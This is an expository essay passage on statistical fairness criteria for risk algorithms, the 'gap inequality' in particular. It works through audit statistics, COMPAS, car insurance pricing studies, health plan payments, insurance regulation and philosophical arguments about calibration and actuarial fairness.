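Baumann and Loi prefer to compare people who pay the same premium, which avoids having to decide which customers are equally risky. Among customers who pay $800, expected claims average $760 in A and $867 in B, so those in A get less cover for their money. Comparing whole groups also avoids that decision. Expected claims average $600 in both groups, but premiums average $650 in A and $550 in B, so the predicted gap is $100 and the true gap is zero. Sampling error aside, an auditor could find both differences from recorded claims without knowing who drives at night, as long as the records were equally complete for both groups.

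## Testing the inequality on real data

Suppose an auditor has scores and outcomes for 2,000 members of group A and 500 members of group B, and finds that the predicted gap is 3 percentage points wider than the gap in outcomes. The algorithm may exaggerate the gap, or chance may have produced the excess in this sample. To judge which, the auditor needs the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from one sample to the next.

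1. For each person, subtract the outcome from the score. The result is that person's error.
2. Average the errors in each group. A's average minus B's is the estimate of e_A − e_B, here 3 points.
3. Find the standard deviation of the errors in each group, s_A and s_B. If the groups have n_A and n_B members, the standard error is √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).
4. Add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate to get the upper 95% confidence limit, and subtract the same amount to get the lower one.

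A standard deviation of 0.45 is typical of weak predictions when about 30% of people have the outcome. If both groups have this standard deviation, the standard error is 0.45 × √(1/2,000 + 1/500) = 0.0225, or 2.25 points, and the confidence limits are −0.7 and 6.7 points. The data are therefore consistent with an algorithm that exaggerates the gap by 6 points or one that doesn't exaggerate it at all.

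The auditor also needs to choose a tolerance before seeing the data. With a tolerance of 2 points, the auditor can only conclude that the inequality holds if the upper limit is below 2, and that it fails if the lower limit is above 2. Neither is true here, so the test is inconclusive.

This algorithm would have passed an ordinary significance test, because its excess of 3 points is not significantly different from zero. With a thousand times as many people, an excess of 0.2 points would fail the same test. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*, therefore recommend that an insurer pass only if the data show that any disparity is smaller than the tolerance. Their method, called equivalence testing, checks both confidence limits, which suits base rate tracking. The gap inequality requires checking only the upper limit, because it allows the predicted gap to be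 smaller than the true one.

Under this approach, a fair algorithm can fail for lack of data. In the example, an algorithm with no excess would need groups of about 15,700 and 3,900 members to have an 80% chance of passing. Adding people to the larger group alone would barely help, because with 500 people in B, the standard error stays above 2 points however many there are in A. Insurance claims vary even more. Among drivers like Ruth, who have a 5% chance of an $8,000 claim, groups of 2,000 and 500 give a standard error of $87, more than a fifth of her $400 premium. Huang and Hooker recommend treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, not to punish.

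### What the standard error leaves out

The formula accounts for random variation in the test sample but not in the training of the model. Wang and Russakovsky point out that retraining the same kind of model from a different random start often leaves its accuracy almost unchanged but shifts its fairness measures noticeably. Of the 48 fairness papers they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, 25 reported such measures without error bars.

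Averaging signed errors avoids a bias in calibration error, which tends to make scores look worse for smaller groups. Suppose everyone in two groups has a true risk of 50% and a score of 50%. If one group has 20 people and the other has 500, the outcome rate will typically differ from 50% by about 9 points in the first and 2 points in the second. A measure that ignores the direction of these differences makes the scores look worse for the smaller group, although they are perfect for both. Petersen and colleagues warn that this bias matters especially in fairness tests, which often compare groups of different sizes. Positive and negative chance errors cancel on average, so a group's mean signed error doesn't have this bias, though it is still less precise in a small group.

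Assigning people to the wrong group can also distort the result. Insurers often don't know their customers' race, so auditors estimate it from names and addresses. Suppose 80% of the people an auditor labels as A really belong to A, and so do 20% of those labelled B. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the scores, the measured excess will be 60% of the real one, so an excess of 5 points will be measured as 3. Huang and Hooker add that mistakes related to the scores can create a disparity where none exists.

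In medicine, a correct score can look wrong because doctors act on it. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of dying without treatment, and an average score of 30%. If doctors treat half of them and treatment cuts those patients' risk to 10%, only 20% of the group will die, and the scores will seem to overstate the group's risk by 10 points. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) therefore compares scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

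Their method also searches for the subgroups whose risk a model gets most wrong, instead of testing a fixed list. In six models that predicted deaths after a heart attack, it repeatedly found differences by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Part of the error in any subgroup the search picks out may be due to chance, and results for very small subgroups are unstable. Neher and Wolfson recommend checking the findings on new data.

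### COMPAS

Two studies of COMPAS seem to disagree about whether its predictions match the difference in reoffending between groups. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Victor Crespo and colleagues compared average predicted risks with reoffending rates in four ways and found significant departures from base rate tracking in all four. Wang and Russakovsky found that bias amplification between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every cut-off.

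The second result is less reassuring than it sounds. For two groups and one yes-or-no prediction, Wang and Russakovsky's measure equals (e_A − e_B)/2, half the amount by which the decision gap exceeds the true gap. By ProPublica's counts, 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a medium or high rating. This 24-point gap was twice the 12-point gap in rearrests, yet it gives a value of only 0.06. A cut-off so strict that nobody got a high rating would give −0.06. Both values look small, especially beside the 0.21 gap in false positive rates, but they represent very different treatment of the two groups.

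The excess at ProPublica's cut-off is also too large to be due to chance. Its standard error is 1.5 points, with confidence limits of 9.5 and 14.4 points. The gap inequality therefore clearly fails as a statement about the ratings.

It is harder to tell whether the scores themselves exaggerate the gap, because COMPAS scores are ranks. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) explains that they are deciles of the predicted probability of rearrest, so a score of 8 places a defendant in the eighth decile and does not mean an 80% risk. Different ways of converting these ranks into probabilities can give opposite answers. The table applies three conversions to ProPublica's counts.

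| Probability assigned to a low and a higher-risk rating | Average for black defendants | Average for white defendants | Predicted gap | Excess over the rearrest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points | +12.0 |
| 20% and 70% | 49.4% | 37.4% | 12.0 points | −0.1 |
| 32% and 62% | 49.5% | 42.3% | 7.2 points | −4.8 |

The first conversion treats each rating as a yes-or-no prediction. The second treats percentile ranks as probabilities and uses the midpoint of each rating's range. Scores of 1 to 4 cover the lowest 40% of the ranking, so they get 20%, and scores of 5 to 10 cover the rest, so they get 70%. The third gives each rating the rearrest rate of all black and white defendants who received it. With only two ratings, the predicted gap is always 24 points multiplied by the difference between the probabilities assigned to them, so the inequality holds if those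 probabilities are no more than about 50 points apart.

The third conversion is the most defensible interpretation of the ratings, and it understates the gap because black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same rating. Using all ten scores would preserve more information. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) found only a small difference in calibration between black and white defendants across the ten scores, which was not statistically significant and mostly favoured black defendants.

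A careful conversion should therefore give a predicted gap close to the gap in rearrests. This does not refute Crespo and colleagues, because a difference of about 3 points would be statistically significant in a data set the size of ProPublica's. It also does not establish how courts use the tool. A judge sees the rank and the label, and may make a different conversion, such as reading an 8 as an 80% risk.

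An error in ProPublica's data changes the base rates but probably not the conclusion about the ratings. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the error had raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, with little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. If correcting it removes the same share of the rearrested people from every cell of ProPublica's table, the mean error of the ratings rises from 7 to 14 points for black defendants and from −5 to 1 for white defendants. The difference between the two groups increases only slightly, from 12 points to 13.

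Wang and Russakovsky warn against treating low bias amplification as evidence that a risk tool is fair. The records may be biased, and a person's risk is not fixed, so a court that only tries to predict it may miss a chance to reduce it.

### Car insurance

In 2017, ProPublica and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with claims in four American states. Insurers had long said that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more because accidents there cost more. The reporters asked every state for claims by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them, according to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*.

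The reporters compared each insurer's quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, with the average liability payout per insured car in the same zip code. Premiums were more than 10% higher in minority zip codes than in other zip codes with similar payouts at 33 of 34 companies in Illinois, 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. Outside Illinois, this difference appeared only in the zip codes with the highest payouts.

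This comparison is between places with equal claims. The gap inequality is about whole groups, which we can compare using Huang and Hooker's averages from the Illinois data.

| Illinois, yearly average | Minority zip codes | Other zip codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium quoted | $482 | $356 | $126 |
| Claims per insured car | $179 | $161 | $19 |
| Premium minus claims | $303 | $195 | $108 |

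Premiums also have to cover expenses and profit, which may rise with expected claims. In the other zip codes, the average premium was 2.2 times the average claims. Applying the same multiple to minority zip codes would justify a difference of about $41, which leaves $85 unexplained.

The industry's main objection was that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with every driver's claims. James Lynch, chief actuary of the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute, raised it in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). The objection has merit. Suppose average claims are $300 per car in two areas, in one because the roads are dangerous and in the other because many of the drivers are young. The teacher's expected claims might be $240 in the first area and $160 in the second, so charging her 50% more in the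 first would be actuarially fair even though average claims are the same. ProPublica found similar results with 44 different driver profiles, but that doesn't answer the objection, because each test still compared premiums for a single kind of driver with everybody's claims.

Lynch also objected that the study ignored differences in policy limits in most of the states and did not consider how insurers set prices where they have few customers. Two state regulators also criticised the study, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017). California's insurance department said that one insurer's losses in a zip code may differ significantly from the industry average. The Illinois department called the method incomplete and oversimplified.

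ProPublica could check the California objection for one insurer, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a 2015 filing. The correlation between those losses and the state's figures was only 0.43 (Huang and Hooker give 0.96, apparently by mistake), but using Nationwide's losses raised the disparity at one of its subsidiaries from 14% to 21%. Nobody outside the industry could run the same check for other insurers. ProPublica and Consumer Reports pointed out, in a reply published in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017), that insurers had not released their losses by zip code.

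The industry later made its own comparison. In *Rating Automobile Insurance*, Lynch (2021) told state legislators that the following figures showed no sign of overcharging. They appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims.

| | Other neighbourhoods | Minority neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| Rest of Illinois | 58.5% | 57.2% |
| Missouri | 62.6% | 66.0% |
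| Texas | 66.0% | 70.2% |

A loss ratio is a group's average claims divided by its average premium. The ratio form of the gap inequality therefore holds when the higher-risk group's loss ratio is at least as high as the other group's. If minority neighbourhoods have higher claims, the inequality holds in three of these comparisons and narrowly fails in the rest of Illinois. Loss ratios also suit the question better than ProPublica's quotes, because they compare what all drivers paid with what all drivers claimed.

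But the figures come from an insurers' association, and they pool companies that may price very differently. Separating Chicago from the rest of Illinois also removes part of the gap. Drivers in Chicago's minority neighbourhoods got back 55 cents of each premium dollar, while drivers in other neighbourhoods elsewhere in the state got back 58.5 cents. A comparison within Chicago leaves out this difference. ProPublica also found much smaller disparities within the city, where a 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover.

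Huang and Hooker applied their equivalence test to the Illinois quotes, comparing zip codes with similar claims and allowing for a separate price level in Chicago. They set a tolerance of $18.51, or 5% of the average premium, and also required the ratio of premiums to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 companies failed. The estimated excess in minority zip codes ranged from $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%. The two companies with the smallest disparities were well within the ratio limit and failed only the dollar limit, so their result depended on the choice of tolerance.

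The test removes doubts about chance, but it doesn't resolve Lynch's objection, because it uses the same quotes and average claims. Huang and Hooker say a regulator should ask for an insurer's full pricing rules and the insurer's own losses before drawing conclusions about the cause. Such data remain scarce. *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (The Markup, 2024) also examined premiums by neighbourhood, but did not assess disparate impact based on insurers' past losses.

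### Payments to health plans

In some health insurance markets, a public body uses a formula to predict members' spending and pays insurers more for those it expects to be expensive. If the formula underpredicts a group's spending, insurers lose money on its members and have a reason to design plans that discourage them from enrolling. In *Fair regression for health care spending* (2020), Anna Zink and Sherri Rose studied ways to correct such formulas.

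One measure is the mean residual difference. A residual is a person's actual spending minus their predicted spending, and the mean residual difference is the group's average residual minus everyone else's. This equals the true gap minus the predicted gap, so a positive value means the formula understates the difference in cost.

Suppose that 10% of members have a chronic illness and cost $10,000 a year on average, while the rest cost $4,000. A formula predicts $8,200 for the chronically ill members and $4,200 for the rest. Total payments match total spending, but the average residuals are $1,800 and −$200 respectively, so the mean residual difference is $2,000. The predicted gap of $4,000 is smaller than the true gap of $6,000, so the gap inequality holds, although an insurer would lose an average of $1,800 on each chronically ill member. As with the diabetes scores, the inequality does not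 protect the higher-risk group when its members need a high prediction.

Zink and Rose tested their methods on American insurance records, focusing on people with mental health or substance use disorders. They added a penalty or a constraint to the regression to reduce underpayment for this group. This improved measures of group fairness by as much as 98%, while overall fit fell by only about 4%. A formula can therefore be badly wrong about a group's average even when correcting the error reduces overall accuracy only slightly.

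### What the law compares

American insurance law has a rule similar to the gap inequality. States generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under the model rating law of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, unfair discrimination exists when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". This rule covers price differences that are too small as well as too large, so it is closer to base rate tracking than to the one-sided inequality.

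The main difference is which groups are considered. An insurer has to justify the classes it uses for pricing, such as young drivers or a territory. It does not usually have to show that the average premiums of black and white customers differ by no more than their average claims. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes unfair discrimination, which has no statistical support, from unlawful discrimination, which a state forbids regardless of statistical support. Its third term, unjust discrimination, covers differences that society has come to find undesirable, even if they are legal and accurate.

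A price based on driving records can meet the legal standard and still exaggerate the risk gap between two groups. The Academy describes a study of traffic stops in North Carolina, where police were 63% more likely to stop black drivers than white drivers, even though black drivers drove less. A black driver and an equally safe white driver may therefore have different records. If violations predict claims among all drivers together, an insurer can justify charging for them, even though the charge overstates black drivers' risk. Comparing mean errors by race could reveal this, but many insurers don't collect data on race, and the law forbids some of them to do so.

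European Union law forbids some differences in premiums even when they are accurate. A 2004 directive banned sex-based premiums but let member states allow them where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exception, effective from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The rule forbids charging a man and a woman differently because of their sex, but it doesn't restrict the average premiums of the two groups. Insurers may still use a factor that is correlated with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if it is a risk factor in its own right. Premiums that match the true gap exactly are therefore unlawful if the insurer used sex to set them, and lawful premiums can exaggerate the gap, as the group-blind scores did in the warning-sign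 example.

Newer rules address algorithms directly, and many compare prices or approvals without comparing claims. Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination in insurance algorithms in 2021, and its insurance division published detailed tests for life insurance in 2023. Huang and Hooker still described these tests as a draft in May 2026. Under the draft, an insurer estimates applicants' race and checks whether approval rates and premiums differ significantly between races, with or without a short list of approved controls. A significant difference passes if it is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium for prices. If it is larger, the insurer looks for variables that may be proxies for race.

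The draft thus limits the predicted gap, whatever the true gap is. Suppose one group's expected claims are 10% higher than another's and an insurer's prices reflect this exactly. The prices satisfy the gap inequality but fail the 5% limit, unless the approved controls account for the difference. If the true gap is zero, an insurer could charge one group 4% more and still pass the 5% limit.

The American Council of Life Insurers proposed a different test in 2024. It checks whether the relationship between the model's predictions and actual outcomes stays the same when race is added to the analysis. Huang and Hooker classify this as a test of predictive equity, which uses claims but does not guarantee that the predicted risk gap matches the true one.

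Other regulators have been less specific. Under New York's 2024 guidance, insurers should find the variables that cause differences between groups and show that these are not stand-ins for a protected trait. The guidance lists several measures but doesn't specify whether to apply them before or after adjusting for differences in risk. Guidance for life insurers in Singapore suggests keeping the ratio between groups within 0.8 to 1.2, according to PartnerRe's *When Testing Life Insurance Models, What's Fair About Fairness Metrics and Methods?* The EU's AI Act places obligations on high-risk insurance systems but sets no numerical limit on group differences. Australia has no formal rules for fairness testing, and a Canadian bill on AI lapsed in 2025.

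PartnerRe, a reinsurer, objects that common fairness measures cannot distinguish a justified difference from bias. It simulated one risk score that predicted outcomes within each group and another that merely reflected group membership. Selection rates and error rates were much the same for both. A test of mean errors would add the missing comparison with outcomes, but both scores could pass it, because a score that only reflects group membership can have the right average for each group.

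## Whether fairness requires it

The law neither requires the gap inequality nor reliably permits prices that satisfy it, so the case for it has to be moral. Eva has made the most direct argument, which has three premises, though he leaves the third mostly implicit.

1. An algorithm may treat two groups differently only if they differ in a relevant respect, and only in proportion to that difference.
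2. When the task is to predict an outcome, the relevant difference is the difference between the groups' base rates.
3. The difference between the groups' average scores measures how differently the algorithm treats them.

It follows that the predicted gap must not exceed the true gap.

Eva presents the inequality as a necessary condition of fairness, not a sufficient one. Refuting this claim therefore requires a fair algorithm that violates the inequality, not an unfair one that satisfies it. He adds that much of his argument also applies if a violation is only evidence of unfairness.

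### Testing the premises

The first premise sets a maximum for the predicted gap but no minimum. Eva needs the further claim that groups with different risks should get different scores. His example is a court whose algorithm gives women and men similar scores although women reoffend much less often, which he considers manifestly unfair. A supporter of community rating can accept the first premise and reject the further claim, at least for insurance.

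There may be reasons other than risk to treat groups differently. For example, a lender might owe better terms to a group that it cheated in the past. Eva answers that statistical criteria apply to predictions, not to decisions, so the lender could score everyone accurately and then set a more lenient cut-off for that group. This answer works for a lender or a court, which has to turn a score into a decision, but it works less well for an insurer, because a premium is close to being the prediction itself.

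In support of the second premise, Eva points out that it is hard to measure how similar two individuals are. A second algorithm could select the characteristics that best predict the outcome, but that algorithm might be unfair too, and equally accurate algorithms might select different characteristics. Human judges might be prejudiced. Comparing the base rates of two groups requires none of these choices.

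A group's base rate doesn't show how risk is spread within the group. Suppose everyone in one group has a 50% risk of default, while half of another group has a 10% risk and the other half has a 90% risk. The base rates are equal, but a bank that lends only to people with a risk below 20% would lend to nobody in the first group and to half of the second. The second premise is therefore more plausible for average scores than for decisions based on a cut-off.

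A harder objection is that injustice can raise a group's base rate. If lenders have overcharged a group for years, its members may default more often as a result. The base rate then measures how likely they are to default, but it is doubtful whether their higher rate should count against them. Eva leaves this question aside, but observes that a rule based on similar individuals has the same difficulty, because membership of the group would itself predict default. That is a reason not to prefer the rival rule, but it does not support the premise.

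The third premise is doubtful because errors within a group can cancel. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, discusses a case from Eva's 2022 article in which an algorithm scores four equally common kinds of driver by credit rating alone.

| Drivers | Score | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
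| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

Young and old drivers both have an average score of 7.5% and a base rate of 3.75%, so the predicted gap and the true gap are both zero. Old drivers are safer than young drivers among those with a score of 5%, but riskier among those with a score of 10%. Eva concludes that the algorithm does not systematically favour either age group and is fair. Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and the generous treatment of old drivers with bad credit does little to help that person. Young drivers can also complain, because bad credit doubles their score without changing their risk.

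Eva can reply that neither complaint is about how the algorithm treats the old as a group compared with the young. He says something similar about the swapped mortgage scores. The swap is unfair to the strong applicant but not necessarily to the group, and calibration within groups would detect such swaps if there were many. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the third premise, because average scores measure only whether an algorithm puts a whole group at a disadvantage.

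### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a counterexample to the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. No other method could be expected to do as well, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in.

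| | Coins | Average score | Base rate | Predicted heads | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Room B | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The table assumes that heads come up exactly as often as the labels imply. Hedden considers eleven criteria, including equal error rates, and shows that this algorithm violates ten of them at once, even though the base rates are equal. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, he concludes that fairness requires none of the ten. The only criterion he does not rule out is calibration within groups, because scores that equal the true chances are always calibrated.

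Hedden's argument also doesn't refute the gap inequality for scores, since the predicted gap and the true gap are both zero here. Stewart points out that the argument cannot refute base rate tracking, because base rate tracking follows from calibration. The algorithm's yes-or-no predictions do violate the inequality, however. It predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B, a decision gap of 10 points when the true gap is zero. If the algorithm is fair, then fairness does not require yes-or-no predictions to satisfy the inequality.

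These results treat the chance on each label as the true risk. In a few tosses, the share of heads could differ from that chance. With 20 people in each room, the two rooms would get different numbers of heads about 86% of the time. Anyone who used those numbers as base rates would find that perfect scores violated base rate tracking.

Perfect scores could seem to violate the gap inequality by chance too. If everyone in room A had a coin with a 60% chance of heads and everyone in room B had one with a 40% chance, the predicted gap would be 20 points, but the gap in actual heads would be smaller about 43% of the time. Hedden therefore states all his criteria in terms of expected rates. For events without a known chance, he suggests using the probabilities that a reasonable person familiar with the algorithm would assign.

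Hedden argues more against calibration's rivals than for calibration itself. His main argument for it is that if calibration fails, the same score is evidence of different risks in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. But he acknowledges in a footnote that this may support only predictive equity, and that calibration's further requirement, that outcomes match the score, is about accuracy.

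If fairness requires calibration within groups, it also requires whatever that calibration implies, including base rate tracking and the gap inequality. If fairness requires only predictive equity, neither follows, and the inequality needs a separate argument such as Eva's.

Some critics doubt that we can learn much about real algorithms from a case with known chances. Stewart quotes Di Bello and Gong, who argue that a violation may be harmless when scores match the true chances but unfair when they do not. Still, a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion refutes the claim that the criterion is strictly necessary for fairness. Hedden accepts, however, that violating any of the ten criteria may be some evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of that evidence depends on how risk is distributed in the population.

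### Which class a person belongs to

Hu objects that the usual argument for calibration assumes an answer to the reference class problem. In her example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% risk. The next table covers four of the classes Emily belongs to and shows how often members with that score have the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
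|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Defenders of calibration say it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Hu replies that Emily's score has a settled meaning only if we already know which of these classes is the right one for her. Anyone who could find the right class for each person could determine that person's risk directly, without needing calibration to interpret the score.

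Hu also applies the objection to base rate tracking. Eva wrote in 2022 that it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as having a much lower average risk than black applicants if their default rates are not much lower. If this is a claim about individual applicants, it assumes that race is the right class for estimating each one's risk. A white applicant with a steady income may be a safer borrower than a black applicant with large debts, even if the base rates are equal. If Eva's claim is only about groups, it avoids this problem, but Hu thinks it has much less moral force because algorithms score people, not groups.

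The best reply accepts that the claim is about groups but denies that this makes it weak. Suppose an insurer charges the 1,000 members of group A a total of $900,000 when their expected claims total $700,000, and charges members of group B exactly what they are expected to claim. Together, A's members pay $200,000 too much, whether we classify them by age, postcode or credit rating. We may be unable to say which members are overpaying, but some must be. Drivers who use a petrol station with faulty pumps have a similar complaint, even if none of them can prove a personal loss.

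Hu leaves room for this reply. Her objection may not persuade people who already value fairness to groups or who use statistical criteria to look for other kinds of unfairness. However, the reply establishes only that an insurer has overcharged a group, and Emily cannot tell from that whether the insurer has overcharged her.

It also leaves open which groups to compare. Eva would choose groups that matter for social, political, economic or historical reasons. Stewart objects that a fixed list can give odd results. Many anti-discrimination rules do not mention rural people, but a large bias against them would still seem to matter morally.

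### Applying a criterion to every group

Stewart proposes evaluating a criterion by asking what it would require if it had to hold for every possible division of the population. He calls the answer the criterion's ideal of fairness.

| Criterion | What it requires when applied to every group |
|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | A score of 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else |
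| Base rate tracking, by difference | The same |
| Base rate tracking, by ratio | A score of 0 for everyone without the outcome, and a single score for everyone with it |
| Equalised odds | A single score for everyone with the outcome, and a single score for everyone without it |
| Predictive equity | No score shared by a person with the outcome and a person without it |

The proof for the difference form used groups of one person each. The proof for the ratio form needs one more step. Suppose Ana and Dan default on their loans and Ben repays his.

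1. As groups of one, Ana and Dan each have a base rate of 1, so the ratio of average score to base rate is simply their score. The ratios must be equal, so both have the same score, r.
2. Now compare Ana with Dan and Ben together. That pair has an average score of (r + Ben's score)/2 and a base rate of 1/2, so its ratio is r + Ben's score.
3. This must equal Ana's ratio, r, so Ben's score is 0.

The argument does not fix r. If the outcome is graduating from university, every future graduate could have a score of 0.3, and a university that admitted only applicants with scores above 0.5 would reject them all. Stewart considers this a defect of the ratio form because its ideal allows unfair assessments.

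The gap inequality has an even weaker ideal. If each person is treated as a group of one, two people with the same outcome have the same base rate, so they must have the same score. Two people with different outcomes have a true gap of 1, which no difference in scores can exceed. Larger groups add no further restriction. This is also the ideal of equalised odds. Stewart finds it inadequate, because an algorithm could meet it by giving everyone the same score, or by giving people with the outcome lower scores than everyone else.

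A weak ideal doesn't prove that a criterion is unnecessary. As Stewart explains, calibration implies some trivial conditions, such as that the algorithm makes predictions at all. If calibration is necessary for fairness, so are these conditions, even though their ideals are worthless. He thinks ideals are more useful for showing that a set of criteria is not sufficient. For example, the gap inequality, equalised odds and predictive equity are not sufficient for fairness even together, because an algorithm that predicted a 10% risk for everyone who will default and 90% for everyone who won't would satisfy all three for every possible group.

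Someone might object that a standard suited to perfect prediction is a poor guide when nobody can predict perfectly. The economist Amartya Sen has similarly argued that we can often compare two imperfect societies without knowing what a perfect one would be like. Stewart replies that his ideals come from the same criteria that people apply in imperfect cases, but admits that he cannot fully answer the objection.

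### Equal cover for the same premium

Baumann and Loi argue for predictive equity in private insurance. They call it "sufficiency", a technical term that does not imply it is enough for fairness. Suppose that among people who pay an $800 premium, expected claims average $400 for women and $800 for men. The men get twice as much cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread as women for the same price. They conclude that among people who pay the same premium, average expected claims should be the same for each group.

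The argument assumes that customers share only the losses caused by bad luck and that nobody owes a subsidy to people with higher risks. Baumann and Loi use the same assumption to reject equal average premiums for every group. Suppose group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk must pay the same, the groups' average premiums can be equal only if everybody pays the same, so low-risk members would subsidise high-risk members.

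Baumann and Loi also reject equalised odds for insurance, because it compares people by the claims they turn out to make. People buy insurance so that what they pay will not depend on whether they have an accident. They say it would be absurd to require that drivers who go nine years without an accident pay nothing.

The baker analogy supports predictive equity but not the gap inequality. A baker who overprices large loaves overcharges the men and women who buy them by the same amount. Similarly, an insurer that overcharges all high-risk drivers equally satisfies predictive equity, even though the extra charge falls mainly on the group with more high-risk drivers and makes the predicted gap between the groups larger than the true one.

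To rule this out, we need the older idea that each price should match the value of the cover. Baumann and Loi deliberately leave that idea out of their criterion, so that an insurer may adjust prices for other reasons as long as it does so equally across groups. Adding it would give calibration within groups, which implies the gap inequality.

### Objections to pricing by risk

Landes questions whether it is fair to charge people according to their risk. He describes insurance as a cooperative device that pools risks. If so, a premium is a share of the burdens of a joint undertaking, and charging by expected loss is only one way to divide those burdens. Insurers therefore cannot establish that a price is fair just by showing that it is accurate. Landes thinks the issue is pressing because actuarial fairness has influenced reforms of public insurance.

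An article on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2025) makes the related point that people who never claim still benefit from knowing that the pool would have supported them. This explains why lucky customers have no grounds to complain about paying for unlucky ones, but actuarial fairness already accepts that. An argument for subsidising people with higher risks needs a further premise, such as that people should not pay more for risks they did not choose.

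Defenders of risk-based pricing reply that people choose some of their risks. A driver who speeds has a weaker claim to a subsidy than a person with an inherited disease. Baumann and Loi accept that people are not responsible for all their risk, and that charging them only for the part they are responsible for would sometimes require subsidies. But they doubt a society could agree on how to measure that responsibility.

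Heras and colleagues consider a price fair if equally uncertain parties agree to it. Such a price need not match the expected claims, so on their view fairness would not require the gap inequality. But equal uncertainty is hard to achieve when the insurer has a detailed model of the customer's risk and the customer has none.

Another reply is that subsidised premiums may give people less reason to protect themselves. Chalkias (2025), in *That's Not Fair*, describes this as one side of a dilemma for insurance against extreme weather. The other is that premiums that reflect risk become unaffordable for many people in high-risk areas. The reply supports higher premiums only where people can reduce their risk, as homeowners can by installing flood barriers. It doesn't support charging people more because of their age. Restricting insurers can also raise premiums for everyone, which Baumann and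 Loi report was the effect of the European ban on using sex to set premiums.

The most practical reply is adverse selection: low-risk customers tend to leave an insurer that charges everyone the same. Baumann and Loi conclude that uniform pricing requires the state to compel low-risk people to take part, by buying insurance or paying taxes. They accept that this compulsion can be justified, as in health care. Adverse selection therefore limits what a voluntary market can sustain, but it does not show that uniform prices are unfair.

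A voluntary market can also sustain some subsidy, because larger pools have lower running costs per customer. Suppose 1,000 customers have expected claims of $400, 500 have expected claims of $800, and running an insurer costs $150,000 a year. With separate insurers, the low-risk customers would each pay $550 and the high-risk customers $1,100. With a shared insurer, they could pay $540 and $820, which would cover all the costs and leave both groups better off. If they split the running costs equally, they would pay $500 and $900, so a low-risk customer who pays $540 is paying a subsidy of $40.

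These objections are all arguments for making premiums differ by less than risk, which the gap inequality allows. Someone who believes in solidarity can accept the inequality as a limit on how much more a high-risk group pays, but reject base rate tracking, which would forbid any subsidy between the groups.

### Accurate predictions and earlier injustice

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that even perfectly accurate predictions can do harm. He uses "patterned inequality" to mean that a society's advantages follow lines of race or sex. Such patterns encourage employers and others to treat a visible trait as a sign of ability. People who expect to be turned away then have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the stereotype. Segregation and stigma make the damage worse.

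Choosing the people who are likely to do best tends to preserve the pattern, because disadvantage leaves people less likely to succeed. Eidelson thinks this would be a problem even if a decision-maker could foresee the future. Real predictions make it worse, because disadvantaged people who would succeed tend to have less in common with other successful people, so their success is harder to predict.

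Eidelson contrasts his argument with one by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who holds that it is wrong to compound an injustice by using it, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim even worse off. If a woman has a low credit score because an abusive husband ran up debts in her name, a lender who rejects her for that score may compound the wrong she has suffered. Hellman's objection concerns a wrong to a particular person and depends on how the disadvantage came about, whereas Eidelson's is based on the consequences for society and would apply even if the pattern had arisen innocently.

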